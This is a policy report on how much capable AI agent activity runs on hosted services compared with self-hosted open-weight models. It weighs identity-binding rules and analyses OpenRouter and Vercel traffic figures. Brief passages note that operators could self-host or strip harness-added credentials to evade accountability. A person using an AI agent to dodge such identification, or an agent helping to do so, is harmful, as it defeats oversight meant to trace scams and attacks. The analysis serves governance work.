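# How much capable AI agent activity runs on hosted services and how much on self-hosted models

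## What counts as hosted and self-hosted agent activity

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking a series of actions towards a goal, such as reading files, querying a website, or writing a program and checking the result. Some researchers who study agent governance want each agent's actions to carry a credential that can be traced to the person or company behind it. Hosted services, the companies that run models for customers over a network, could attach these credentials most easily because they have the customer's account and handle every request. But people also run models on their own machines. If only hosted services had to identify the agents they run, how much agent activity would the rule cover?

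Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Visibility into AI Agents* that hosted services probably account for "a substantial fraction" of agent activity, but they gave no number. Their reasons were that the most capable models were available only through such services and that using a service may be easier than running a model oneself. Both reasons weaken as downloadable models get better and easier to run.

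Such a rule would require identity binding, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines as authenticating an identity and then linking it to a particular agent or to its actions. The link need not be public. For example, an agent's phone call could carry a tag for tracing the agent's controller if the call turns out to be a scam.

### Weights, tokens and harnesses

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through the developer or its cloud partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen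 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI. For this report, it matters only whether the weights can be downloaded.

Model weights can't identify who operates an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that two agents that start from the same release share the same hash (a short digital fingerprint of the file), so the hash can show only which model an agent runs on. The operator's identity has to come from something else, in practice a customer account.

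Companies count and bill model use in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. The count normally covers the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Agents use a lot of tokens because the record of the task so far goes back into the model at each turn and is counted again.

The harness is the software around the model, which on its own only produces text. Cloudflare's *Harnesses* describes the harness as the loop that builds each prompt, selects tools, handles their results and decides whether the agent should continue or stop. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* similarly describes it as the part that executes the tool and feeds the result back. The harness and the model can run on different machines, which causes confusion in many discussions of "local" agents.

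### One coding agent in four places

An agent's model can run in one of four places:

1. a closed model, at its developer or at one of the developer's cloud partners;
2. an open-weight model, at its own developer's service (DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, sells access to its own models, for example);
3. an open-weight model, at a third-party host, meaning a company that serves models it did not develop;
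4. downloaded weights, on hardware that the agent's operator owns or rents.

The first three are hosted and the fourth is self-hosted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run in all four because other companies have published instructions for connecting it to their models.

Ordinarily, the harness is a program on the programmer's laptop that reads the project, edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes Claude Code as running locally, which is true of the harness but not of the model. Every prompt and answer travels over the network between the laptop and the model. Anthropic holds the customer's account and could attach an identity to it.

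If the programmer's employer buys Claude through a cloud company, the customer record moves to that company. Anthropic's *Feature availability* lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry among the options. Anthropic says that, for its desktop application, the cloud company bills the customer under its own agreement, and that with Amazon or Google the application sends the conversation only to that company's endpoint. With Microsoft, however, Anthropic operates the models even where they run on Microsoft's hardware. A rule for the first place would therefore have to specify whether the duty falls on the company that sells access or the one that operates the model.

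Moving the agent to the second place takes a few lines of settings. Following DeepSeek's *Integrate with Claude Code*, the programmer replaces Anthropic's web address with DeepSeek's and enters a DeepSeek key. The harness on the laptop doesn't change. DeepSeek now has the account, and only DeepSeek could link the model's work to a customer. Its service also maps model names to its own, so a request for a model whose name begins with "claude-opus" goes to DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A survey asking programmers which coding agent they use would record this as Claude Code, although a DeepSeek model did the work.

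To use the third place, the programmer needs a key from Fireworks, an American company that hosts other developers' models. Fireworks AI's *Claude Code* describes a small program that switches the harness to Fireworks. By default, the program sends the main work to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, and, for users with a standard key, sends subsidiary tasks to a DeepSeek model. Fireworks knows who the customer is because it issues the key and sends the bill, but DeepSeek is not involved in the transaction even when its model is used.

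In the fourth case, the programmer downloads the weights and runs them with a program such as Ollama, and the harness sends its requests to an address on the same laptop. The harness still expects a key, so Ollama's *Anthropic compatibility* gives it the word "ollama", with the comment "required but ignored". Ollama also doesn't support the request field that would carry a user's identifier. One of the recommended models needs at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good desktop computer can have. No outside company has a customer record for the model's work. The operator could add an identity voluntarily, but a rule that binds hosts would not require it.

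Even in this setup, Claude Code sends a site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check before fetching a web page, unless the user turns the check off. This happens whichever company provides the model. Anthropic therefore learns a little about where the agent is going, but nothing about what it does there.

Two cases are borderline. Fireworks AI's *Overview* describes an option to deploy the same models inside the customer's own Microsoft cloud subscription. This is best counted as hosted, because Microsoft provides the service and has the customer's account. A customer who rents bare processors from a cloud company and loads the weights themselves is self-hosting. The cloud company has the customer's name but by default can't see what the processors are doing. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for very large self-hosted deployments and ask those customers for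 proof of identification measures. That would be a separate rule with its own privacy drawbacks.

The name of a tool also doesn't show where the model runs. Ollama's *Claude Code* lists cloud models alongside local ones, and a programmer can connect to Ollama's cloud without installing Ollama, so "uses Ollama" may mean the third place or the fourth.

### Open-weight does not mean self-hosted

Most published figures on this subject divide models into open and closed, according to who may download the weights. The identity question depends on who runs the model. These two divisions differ in the second and third places, where the weights are public but a company with a customer list runs the model.

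Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied traffic and listings from the last quarter of 2025 at AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares model hosts and routes requests between them. Of the 29 hosts listed there, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Models with the same name differed between hosts in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how errors were returned, so Li and colleagues measure the service rather than the model. Their data come from one company and don't give global market shares, but they do show how easily a customer can use an open-weight model without downloading its weights.

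Gateways make the confusion worse because they publish the most detailed figures. A gateway passes requests from many customers to many models and can count them. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how OpenRouter, one of the largest gateways, chooses a host. It compares price, speed and reliability from recent traffic, spreads requests among the best candidates and tries another host if a request fails. Each candidate is a company that serves the model over a network, so every token OpenRouter routes to an open-weight model is hosted. The customer normally presents an OpenRouter key, so OpenRouter has the account and the host may know only that the request came from OpenRouter.

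*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. It labels a model open source if its weights are public and closed if access is only through a restricted service. Open models had reached about a third of tokens by late 2025, but none of those tokens were self-hosted. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* adds that people are most likely to self-host models small enough for ordinary computers, and that this use never appears in OpenRouter's data. The open share of a gateway's traffic therefore cannot be used to estimate self-hosting.

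The gap between open-weight use and self-hosting may well widen. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) hypothesizes that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them themselves, because hosts handle the hardware and maintenance. The data for testing this are poor. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and has found no breakdown by type of model from the largest cloud companies, which probably host a good deal of this traffic.

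### The coverage formula

Coverage is the part of agent activity that would carry an identity under a given rule. With the four places numbered as above, it is

C = Σ wᵢpᵢ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

Here wᵢ is the share of all agent activity in place i, so the four shares add up to 1, and pᵢ is the fraction of that activity that would carry an identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shares are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the identified fractions are 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0. Then C = 0.45 + 0.02 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.62. An analyst who mistook open-weight for self-hosted would set the second and third terms to zero and get 0.45.

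The shares measure activity rather than agents because one agent can run in several places at once. A harness may send hard steps to a closed model and routine ones to a model on the user's laptop. Chan and colleagues also note that a user may assemble an agent from several companies' systems.

Under a rule that binds only hosts, p₄ is zero. It could rise if websites and banks began to refuse agents without credentials, since self-hosters would have a reason to get them. For the hosted places, p is between 0 and 1, because a host may know a customer only by an email address and a payment card, or may be in a country where the rule does not apply.

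A hosted model's actions can also reach a website without a credential. When Claude Code runs on a laptop, Anthropic's model produces the instruction to contact a website, but the harness carries it out over the laptop's own connection. Anthropic can record which customer requested what, but the website receives an identity only if the harness sends one, and a user who controls the laptop could remove it. Anthropic also offers a version of Claude Code that runs the harness on its own virtual machines and sends all outbound traffic through a proxy, where a credential would be much harder to remove. So p is higher for a rule that requires hosts to keep records for investigators than for one that requires every action to arrive with a credential.

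### The choice of unit

"Share of activity" has no meaning until someone chooses what to count, and that choice can matter more than any of the data. For example, suppose two agents work on the same day. Agent A runs on a closed hosted model and carries an identity. It completes ten tasks, each of which would take a skilled person a day. Agent B runs on a downloaded model and carries no identity. It completes a hundred tasks, of which ninety-nine are ten-minute chores and one is a break-in at a company, which would also take a skilled person a day.

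The quantities are hypothetical but based on published figures. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks of varying difficulty, found that its strongest locally run model used about 62,000 tokens per text task and 81,000 per task with images, while many commercial models used more than 200,000. In this example, A uses 200,000 tokens per task and B uses 80,000. Constellation Research describes agents that make 20 or 50 model calls per task, so A makes 20 and B makes 50. The prices are averages that the researchers Nagle and Yue observed on OpenRouter in mid-2025, as reported by MIT Sloan: $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones.

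| Unit | Agent A, hosted | Agent B, self-hosted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 million | 8 million | 20% |
| Requests to a model | 200 | 5,000 | 4% |
| Spending, as invoiced | $3.72 | $0 | 100% |
| Spending, with B's tokens at the hosted price | $3.72 | $1.84 | 67% |
| Day-long tasks completed | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Serious harms | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Every row in the table is correct, but each measure weights activity differently. Spending gives more weight to closed models, which cost more per token, and omits self-hosting, because the money goes on electricity and graphics cards rather than to a model company. Token counts give more weight to wordy models, so one that needs three times the text for the same job counts three times as much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents and finds that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Counting products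 this way would class almost all activity as hosted, but it gives an agent with a thousand users the same weight as one with ten million.

For a rule meant to ensure accountability, long tasks and harms are more relevant measures than tokens, but they are much harder to count. The harm weights may also change in response to the rule. Chan and colleagues observe that a malicious actor could run an agent outside the hosted services to avoid detection. If a hosted-only rule pushed some of those people onto their own hardware, w₄ would rise when measured by harm but barely change when measured by tokens.

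## OpenRouter's record of developer traffic

OpenRouter sells developers credit to spend on models from many companies. Stripe, the payments company that agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, says it offers more than 400 models from over 80 hosts. OpenRouter's traffic is all hosted, but it shows how one large group of customers divides its use between closed and open-weight models, and roughly how much of that use comes from agents.

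### What OpenRouter records

For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the host, the tokens in and out, the speed and whether the model called a tool. Aubakirova and colleagues studied these logs for billions of requests, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They never saw the prompts or answers. They located customers by the billing location on each account, so OpenRouter already has payment details that an identity rule could build on. More than half of the usage came from outside the United States.

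Classifying tasks was harder than telling open models from closed ones. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and responses through a commercial Google classifier, which reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returns subject labels. The researchers then grouped these labels into categories such as programming, roleplay and translation. The sample includes only customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The labels are consistent only from May 2025 onward.

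This method probably works less well for agents than for chat. An agent's request usually opens with the harness's standing instructions, and 1,000 characters is a small part of an average prompt of over 6,000 tokens. Some labels may therefore describe the harness rather than the task. The categories also depend on where the boundaries are drawn. In one version of the study, Aubakirova and colleagues include adult content in roleplay, where it makes up 15.4% of the tokens, but in the web version they list it separately.

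Three of the study's five authors worked at OpenRouter. The other two, including the lead author, worked at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenRouter. The study concludes that developers need many models, which would make a gateway like OpenRouter more valuable. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial outside check. Its authors collected OpenRouter's public usage pages themselves and compared them with customer data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, so they also have interests, but different ones from OpenRouter and a16z.

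### The position at the end of 2025

Aubakirova and colleagues reported an open-weight share of about a third for late 2025, which was above the year's average. Over the whole year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens, other open-weight models 13.7%, and closed models from outside China about 70%, with the remaining 3% or so presumably going to closed Chinese models. The Chinese open-weight share was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and came close to 30% in some weeks of 2025.

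For the same period, Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of traffic stayed below 30% and had fallen since August 2025, whereas Aubakirova and colleagues describe steady growth. One possible reason for the difference is that Demirer and colleagues left out free requests in some of their analyses. Both groups agree that closed models handled most of the traffic, even though Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores.

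People used open-weight and closed models for different things. Roleplay, such as interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, while programming made up only 15–20%. Across all models, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. If open-weight models handled a third of all tokens, and 15–20% of those were for programming, then open-weight programming was 5–7% of all tokens, or between a tenth and an eighth of programming tokens. This estimate is rough because the figures come from slightly different periods, but it fits the study's finding that closed models did most of the coding.

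The difference matters because most agent-like use appeared in programming. Programming requests often contained more than 20,000 input tokens, far more than other kinds of requests. Open-weight models therefore probably had a smaller share of agent traffic in 2025 than their one-third share of all traffic.

Aubakirova and colleagues had no direct count of agents. They used several substitutes:

- **Tool calls.** They measured the share of tokens in requests that ended with the model calling a tool, and it rose during 2025. This measure misses the last step of an agent's task, when the model writes its answer without calling anything, and it includes a chatbot that makes a single web search.
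- **Reasoning models.** Models built to reason before answering went from almost none of the tokens in early 2025 to more than half. The measure counts everything such a model processes, including ordinary chat.
- **Length.** The average request grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. Long requests are typical of agents, but also of people who paste in long documents.

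Early in 2025, tool use was concentrated in a few closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7. By autumn it had spread to other models, including the open-weight GLM 4.5. The researchers thought agents would soon account for most model use, if they didn't already, but they gave no percentage.

### The rankings in 2026

The 2025 study is badly out of date as a description of OpenRouter. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in a week in late November 2025 and 210 trillion in the week ended 22 November 2026. The number of Chinese models among the nine most used rose from one to six over the same period.

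Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. August was also the first month in which an open model led by number of requests. On 3 August, DeepSeek took first place from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. Open models' gains are therefore not only a result of their using more tokens per request.

Most news reports on the rankings divide models by country, and their figures should be read carefully. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Chinese models 61.2 trillion tokens for 7–13 September, up 7.9% from the previous week. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists the top ten models for that previous week. The seven Chinese models in the top nine total 56.7 trillion tokens, and a 7.9% rise from there gives 61.2 trillion. So the reported "Chinese" total covers only the Chinese models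 in the top nine.

The table shows three weeks of traffic interpreted this way. The October figures come from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026).

| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models in the top nine | US models in the top nine | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44.0 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66.3 |
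| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 79.6 |

The November total is uncertain. The Chinese news item *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席*, from DoNews, gives the same 210 trillion and 8.25% weekly growth for 2–8 November, two weeks earlier. One of the two reports probably has the wrong total. Their figures for individual models differ, so the doubt applies mainly to the total and to shares calculated from it.

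A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to whether its weights are public. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) lists three American models in November's top nine: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first two are closed, but Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest in 2025.

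Among the Chinese models near the top of OpenRouter's ranking in 2026, only the previews are hard to classify as open or closed, because a developer can offer a preview through its service before releasing any weights. Tencent's Hy4 preview led the ranking in early September, and Step 5 Preview, from the Shanghai company StepFun, came fourth in October. The ranking doesn't show whether a model's weights are public, and Mozilla had to use a separate "licence unconfirmed" class in its August chart. Open-weight models have 83% of the tokens in the September top ten if Hy4 preview counts as open and 63% if it doesn't, assuming GPT-5.6 Luna is the only other closed model.

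Open-weight models accounted for at least 53% of OpenRouter's tokens in November if all six Chinese models in the top nine were open-weight, or at least 48% without Tencent's newly released Hy4 Flash. If about 30% of the other 47% of tokens also went to open-weight models, roughly the platform-wide rate a year earlier, the total would be two-thirds. Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable central estimate, about double the share at the end of 2025. Anyone with an OpenRouter account could get a firmer figure by downloading the platform's daily token totals and checking each model's licence, although the download lists only the 50 most used public models separately and combines the rest in a single row.

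### How much of the traffic comes from agents

In August 2026 a16z published a chart of OpenRouter data in its newsletter. According to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026), agents were using close to five times as many tokens as human users, and agents' token use had grown about fourteenfold since February. If every token was used by either an agent or a human, agents accounted for a little over 80% of the total. At the same share, agents would account for about 170 trillion tokens a week of November's traffic.

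OpenRouter estimates how much of its traffic comes from agents and how much from humans using seven signals in how the traffic behaves, without asking customers. It hasn't published the weights it uses to combine these signals, so outsiders can't check the result. Borderline cases could account for a lot of traffic. For example, a program that sends ten thousand product descriptions for translation is automated but doesn't take a series of actions towards a goal, so whether its tokens count as agent or human traffic depends on the unpublished weights.

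Agents' share of tokens is also very different from their share of tasks. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, based on a June 2026 interview with OpenRouter's chief operating officer, explains that each turn of an agent includes descriptions of its tools as well as its reasoning, so one task can use more tokens than a hundred human chats. If a task used as many tokens as a hundred chats, agents using five times as many tokens as humans would do one task for every twenty human chats.

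OpenRouter's published figures give the agent share and the ranking of models separately, with no open-weight share for agent traffic alone. The two can still be combined to give a range. Let a be the agent share of all tokens and o the open-weight share. Even if every human token went to an open-weight model, the open-weight share of agent tokens could be no lower than

(a + o − 1) / a

With a at five-sixths and o at two-thirds, open-weight models' minimum share of agent tokens is 60%. The maximum is o / a, or 80%, which would require agents to have used all the open-weight tokens. If o is instead 53%, the lower limit for November, the minimum falls to about 44%. The calculation combines an agent share from August with model shares from November, and it assumes that OpenRouter classifies agents correctly. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with agents on OpenRouter still running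 mostly on closed models, as they probably did in 2025.

Many agents use both closed and open-weight models. *OpenRouter COO*, the software vendor TeamDay's summary of a talk, describes developers who use Claude, GPT or Gemini to plan the work and cheaper models such as Qwen and MiniMax to make the tool calls. In such an agent, the open-weight model may use most of the tokens while the closed model makes the important decisions. Both models run on hosted services, so a rule that applies only to hosts could cover the whole agent, but applying it would require linking requests served by two companies.

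Much less is known about which hosts serve these tokens. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, with most of the new ones serving open-weight models. In the month to early December 2025, 137 open-weight models had a single host, 32 had two, and 14 had at least ten. OpenRouter's page for each model shows tokens for its ten largest hosts, but the rankings total tokens by model and developer, not by host, so they don't show how much of the traffic to DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek in China and how much to American companies running the same weights. This split would matter for an American rule, which could bind the American hosts directly but would have to reach DeepSeek's own service through OpenRouter.

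### How far the sample generalises

Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's users as mainly app developers, disproportionately from young companies, while Azure's customers probably include more established businesses. OpenRouter is also more useful for open-weight models, because its main service is choosing between hosts. A popular open-weight model may have more than twenty hosts with different prices and speeds, while most closed models on OpenRouter had only one, usually the developer. A company that spends $1 million a year on Claude would pay OpenRouter another $55,000 at the standard 5.5% fee and get little choice of host in return. Buying directly makes more sense, and that spending never appears in OpenRouter's data. Open-weight models have a much smaller share in Menlo Ventures' surveys of large companies.

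Price also affects the token counts. Two of the ten most used models in early September were free versions, of MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which together processed 8.7 trillion tokens in a week. Closed models have benefited from free offers too. In 2025 xAI gave away its coding model for a time, so Aubakirova and colleagues left the company out of one chart. Paid traffic has also moved towards cheap models. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compared one week in January with one in November and found that spending grew only 7.6-fold, because the average price per token fell by 83%.

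A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of spending. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, the most used model on OpenRouter, processed 65 trillion tokens in the November week, 31% of the platform's total. But the Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) found in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that it received only 5.2% of spending on writing and implementing software, the type of task with the most spending. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending.

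Open-weight token use can also grow without customers leaving closed models. Lisk (2026), a paper from New York University's business school, used weekly OpenRouter data to estimate how demand shifts when one model's price changes. The shift to other models of the same kind, open or closed, was about fifteen times as strong as the shift to the other kind. The estimate depends on a model of how customers choose, but it suggests that much of the new open-weight traffic is work that developers would not have given to an expensive closed model.

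A single application can noticeably change OpenRouter's totals. In *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use*, the blogger Captain Jack Smith (2026) recorded 629 billion tokens in one day in late May for Hermes Agent, an open-source agent. OpenClaw, the next application in OpenRouter's ranking, had 154 billion. The ranking includes only applications that choose to take part. At 629 billion tokens a day, Hermes Agent would use 4.4 trillion a week, about 16% of the 28 trillion weekly total that OpenRouter's chief operating officer gave in June. If Hermes Agent's developers changed its default model from an open one to a closed one, OpenRouter's open-weight share could fall by several percentage points even if nothing else in the market changed.

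Traffic has become more concentrated since the 2025 study. Aubakirova and colleagues found that no open model had more than about a quarter of open-weight tokens, and they expected the market to stay divided among many models. By November 2026, one DeepSeek model had nearly a third of all tokens, including those from closed models.

The companies that publish these figures have reasons to present them as a picture of the whole market. Stripe, which sells businesses tools for managing their token costs, agreed to pay more than $7 billion for OpenRouter (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*). *OpenRouter & Stripe* (Casado, 2026), from a16z, which also published the chart of agent use, called the sale good for everybody. OpenRouter is more careful, warning on its rankings page that the data describe only its own traffic and leave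 out requests that customers keep private.

OpenRouter is also small compared with the services its data leaves out. Its chief operating officer estimated in June that it handled about 1% of the world's model use. Demirer and colleagues cite public figures showing that Azure's model service alone processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025. OpenRouter took most of that year to process as many. Its traffic has grown more than sevenfold since the June estimate, so its share may now be higher. Even at several times 1%, its data would still miss nearly all hosted activity.

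## Vercel's record of tokens and spending

Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, also runs a gateway that, like OpenRouter, routes tokens only to hosted services. Its sample is smaller than OpenRouter's, at tens of trillions of tokens a month, but each month Vercel publishes how both tokens and spending divide between model developers, and often between kinds of work. Open-weight models' share of tokens is very different from their share of spending.

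### How Vercel builds the index

Vercel's first report, the *AI Gateway production index* (2026), covered seven months of traffic up to April 2026 from more than 200,000 teams. Each later report covers the month before the one in its title, so the "August index" describes July. The months given below refer to when the traffic occurred.

Vercel counts every token that passes through the gateway but estimates spending. Some customers connect using their own keys from model developers, so for consistency Vercel values every request at the developer's published list price. A company that has negotiated a discount therefore counts as if it had paid in full. Caching may also distort the figures, because many developers charge less for text they have recently processed, such as the task record that an agent resends at each turn. The software company Databricks publishes a similar index and prices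 cached tokens at the lower rate. Vercel's notes don't mention cached tokens, and if Vercel values them at the full rate, it overstates spending on agents.

Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) counts only four developers in its open-weight share, all Chinese and all serving their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The share leaves out other open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Read literally, the rule also excludes a DeepSeek model served by an American host. Vercel's "open-weight" traffic therefore corresponds roughly to the second of the four places described earlier, open-weight models served by their own developers. The remainder combines closed models with some third-party hosting of open-weight models.

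Vercel uses a wider rule for the share of enterprise customers running an open-weight model, counting the model no matter which company serves it. In June, about one in eight enterprise customers on the gateway used an open-weight model in production, though such models already had 29% of the tokens.

### The 2026 series

| Month of traffic | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of an open-weight token, as a fraction of the price of other tokens |
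|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | at most 0.34 |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 0.10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 0.17 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 0.13 |

Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) gives only DeepSeek's share for May. DeepSeek rose from under 1% of tokens in April to 17% in May, after the release of its V4 models, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. Open-weight models' share of tokens continued to rise after August, and in October heise online (2026), a German technology news site, reported that it had passed 70% on the gateway for the first time.

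The 20-point jump in August could partly reflect a change in the counting rule. The August figures come from Vercel's September report, which Kitson (2026) summarises in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* without giving the rule. Two details suggest the rule changed. Kitson gives April's open-weight share as 13%, whereas Vercel had earlier published 11%. Vercel also reworded its warning about revisions. Until July it wrote that earlier months might change as data came in, and from August that they might change as its methodology did. However, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, still gives July's share as 36%, the figure Vercel published under the old rule.

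A wider rule could not have produced the whole jump. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Anthropic had 29.8% of July's tokens, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. Adding the 36% for the four open-weight developers leaves 10.7% for everyone else, including the closed models of xAI. If Vercel had reclassified all of that remainder as open-weight, the share would have risen to about 47%, and the other nine points would still have had to come from growth. (Open-weight models from Google and OpenAI could add a little to the reclassified part.)

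Vercel's live chart also suggests that any change in the counting was small. Constellation Research read the open-weight share of tokens from the chart as 28.4% on 24 June and 62% on 22 August, and about half over the two months. Weighting the index's monthly figures by volume gives about 45% for the same period. A wider count might explain this gap of a few points, so most of the August increase was probably real.

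Through at least July, the growth of open-weight models did not reduce the overall use of closed ones. The gateway's total volume grew by 20% in May, 29% in June and 59% in July, reaching about 2.5 times its April level. Over those three months, open-weight tokens grew about eightfold and all other tokens by about three-quarters, while spending on everything other than the four open-weight developers more than doubled. Google was the exception. Its share of tokens fell from 38% in April to 10.7% in July, when its token volume also fell. Most of the share it lost that month went to DeepSeek, largely in consumer applications, where cheap DeepSeek models replaced cheap Google ones.

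### The price of an open-weight token

The ratio in the last column of the table follows from the two shares. In June, open-weight models had 29% of tokens and about 4% of spending, so everything else had 71% of tokens and 96% of spending. Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its price relative to the gateway average, and the ratio of the two is

(4/29) ÷ (96/71) = 0.138 ÷ 1.352 ≈ 0.10

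An open-weight token therefore cost about a tenth as much as a closed one. It cost about a seventh of the gateway's average price (4/29), though Vercel describes it as about a tenth of that average. In August, an open-weight token cost about 0.13 times as much as a closed one, which agrees with Vaughan-Nichols's estimate that closed tokens cost about 7.8 times as much as open-weight ones.

This tenfold gap reflects which models people chose to use, and the discount for a typical open-weight model is much smaller. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, compared list prices in July and found that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about 90% less. It was the most used model on Vercel's gateway in July, with nearly a fifth of all tokens, at a sixteenth of the average price.

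Closed developers also sell very cheap models. In the first half of September, according to Kitson, OpenAI's two expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of the company's tokens on the gateway and 71% of its revenue at list prices. Its cheap Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens as those two but brought in a ninth as much revenue. The expensive models therefore cost at least 18 times as much per token as the cheap ones, a wider gap than the average one between closed and open-weight models.

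The shares and the overall change in price together give the price change for each group. In July the gateway's average price per token fell by 13.6%. The average price of open-weight tokens rose by about 50%, because customers had started using more expensive open-weight models, while the average for other models fell by about 9%. In August the overall average fell by another 23.2%. Open-weight tokens became about 20% cheaper, and other tokens about 5% more expensive. If the counting rule did not change, the whole August decline came from open-weight models, partly because they took a larger share of the traffic and partly because customers moved to cheaper open-weight models.

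### Coding, back-office work and personal assistants

In April, requests that ended with a tool call, a rough sign of agent use, made up 22.2% of requests on Vercel's gateway but used 58.9% of its tokens. Their share of tokens had been 31.6% in October 2025. In April, they used about five times as many tokens on average as other requests. Vercel's first four reports don't break this traffic down by developer, so its figures by type of work are the nearest substitute.

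| Kind of work | Month | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | April | 40% | 20% |
| Coding agents | April | 20% | 22% |
| Back-office agents | June | 5% | 14% |

Personal assistants cost about half the gateway's average per token, coding agents cost slightly more than the average, and back-office agents, which do a company's administrative work, cost nearly three times the average.

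Vercel also published back-office figures for April, but it probably swapped the token and spending shares for back-office agents, app generation and the "other" category. As published, the shares for all eight categories add up to 120% of tokens and 80% of spending. Reversing the three swaps brings the totals to 99.5% and 100.3%. The published figures also give back-office agents 15% of tokens and 5.8% of spending, which would make this work cheap, although Vercel describes it in the accompanying text as work that companies pay extra for. The corrected figures, 5.8% of tokens and 15% of spending, are close to June's.

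Shares of tokens and spending differ most in coding. In May, DeepSeek's models processed 49% of coding agents' tokens but accounted for 4% of the spending, while Anthropic's processed 28% and accounted for 70%. Per token, Anthropic's models therefore cost about 30 times as much as DeepSeek's. By July, coding was the gateway's largest use by tokens. DeepSeek had nearly a third of those tokens, and Anthropic had more than four-fifths of the spending.

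DeepSeek's share of coding fell between May and July, even as its share of all traffic rose from 17% to a quarter. Its growth came from other uses, and in July alone its share of personal-assistant tokens more than tripled. A rising open-weight share across the gateway therefore doesn't show that open-weight models were taking over the longer, more complicated work. For back-office agents, Anthropic led in both tokens and spending in April, with 71% of the tokens and 87% of the spending.

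### GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

Until June, the number of tokens processed by open-weight models on Vercel's gateway grew, but spending on them rose little. Two models built for long agent tasks changed this. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in June at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

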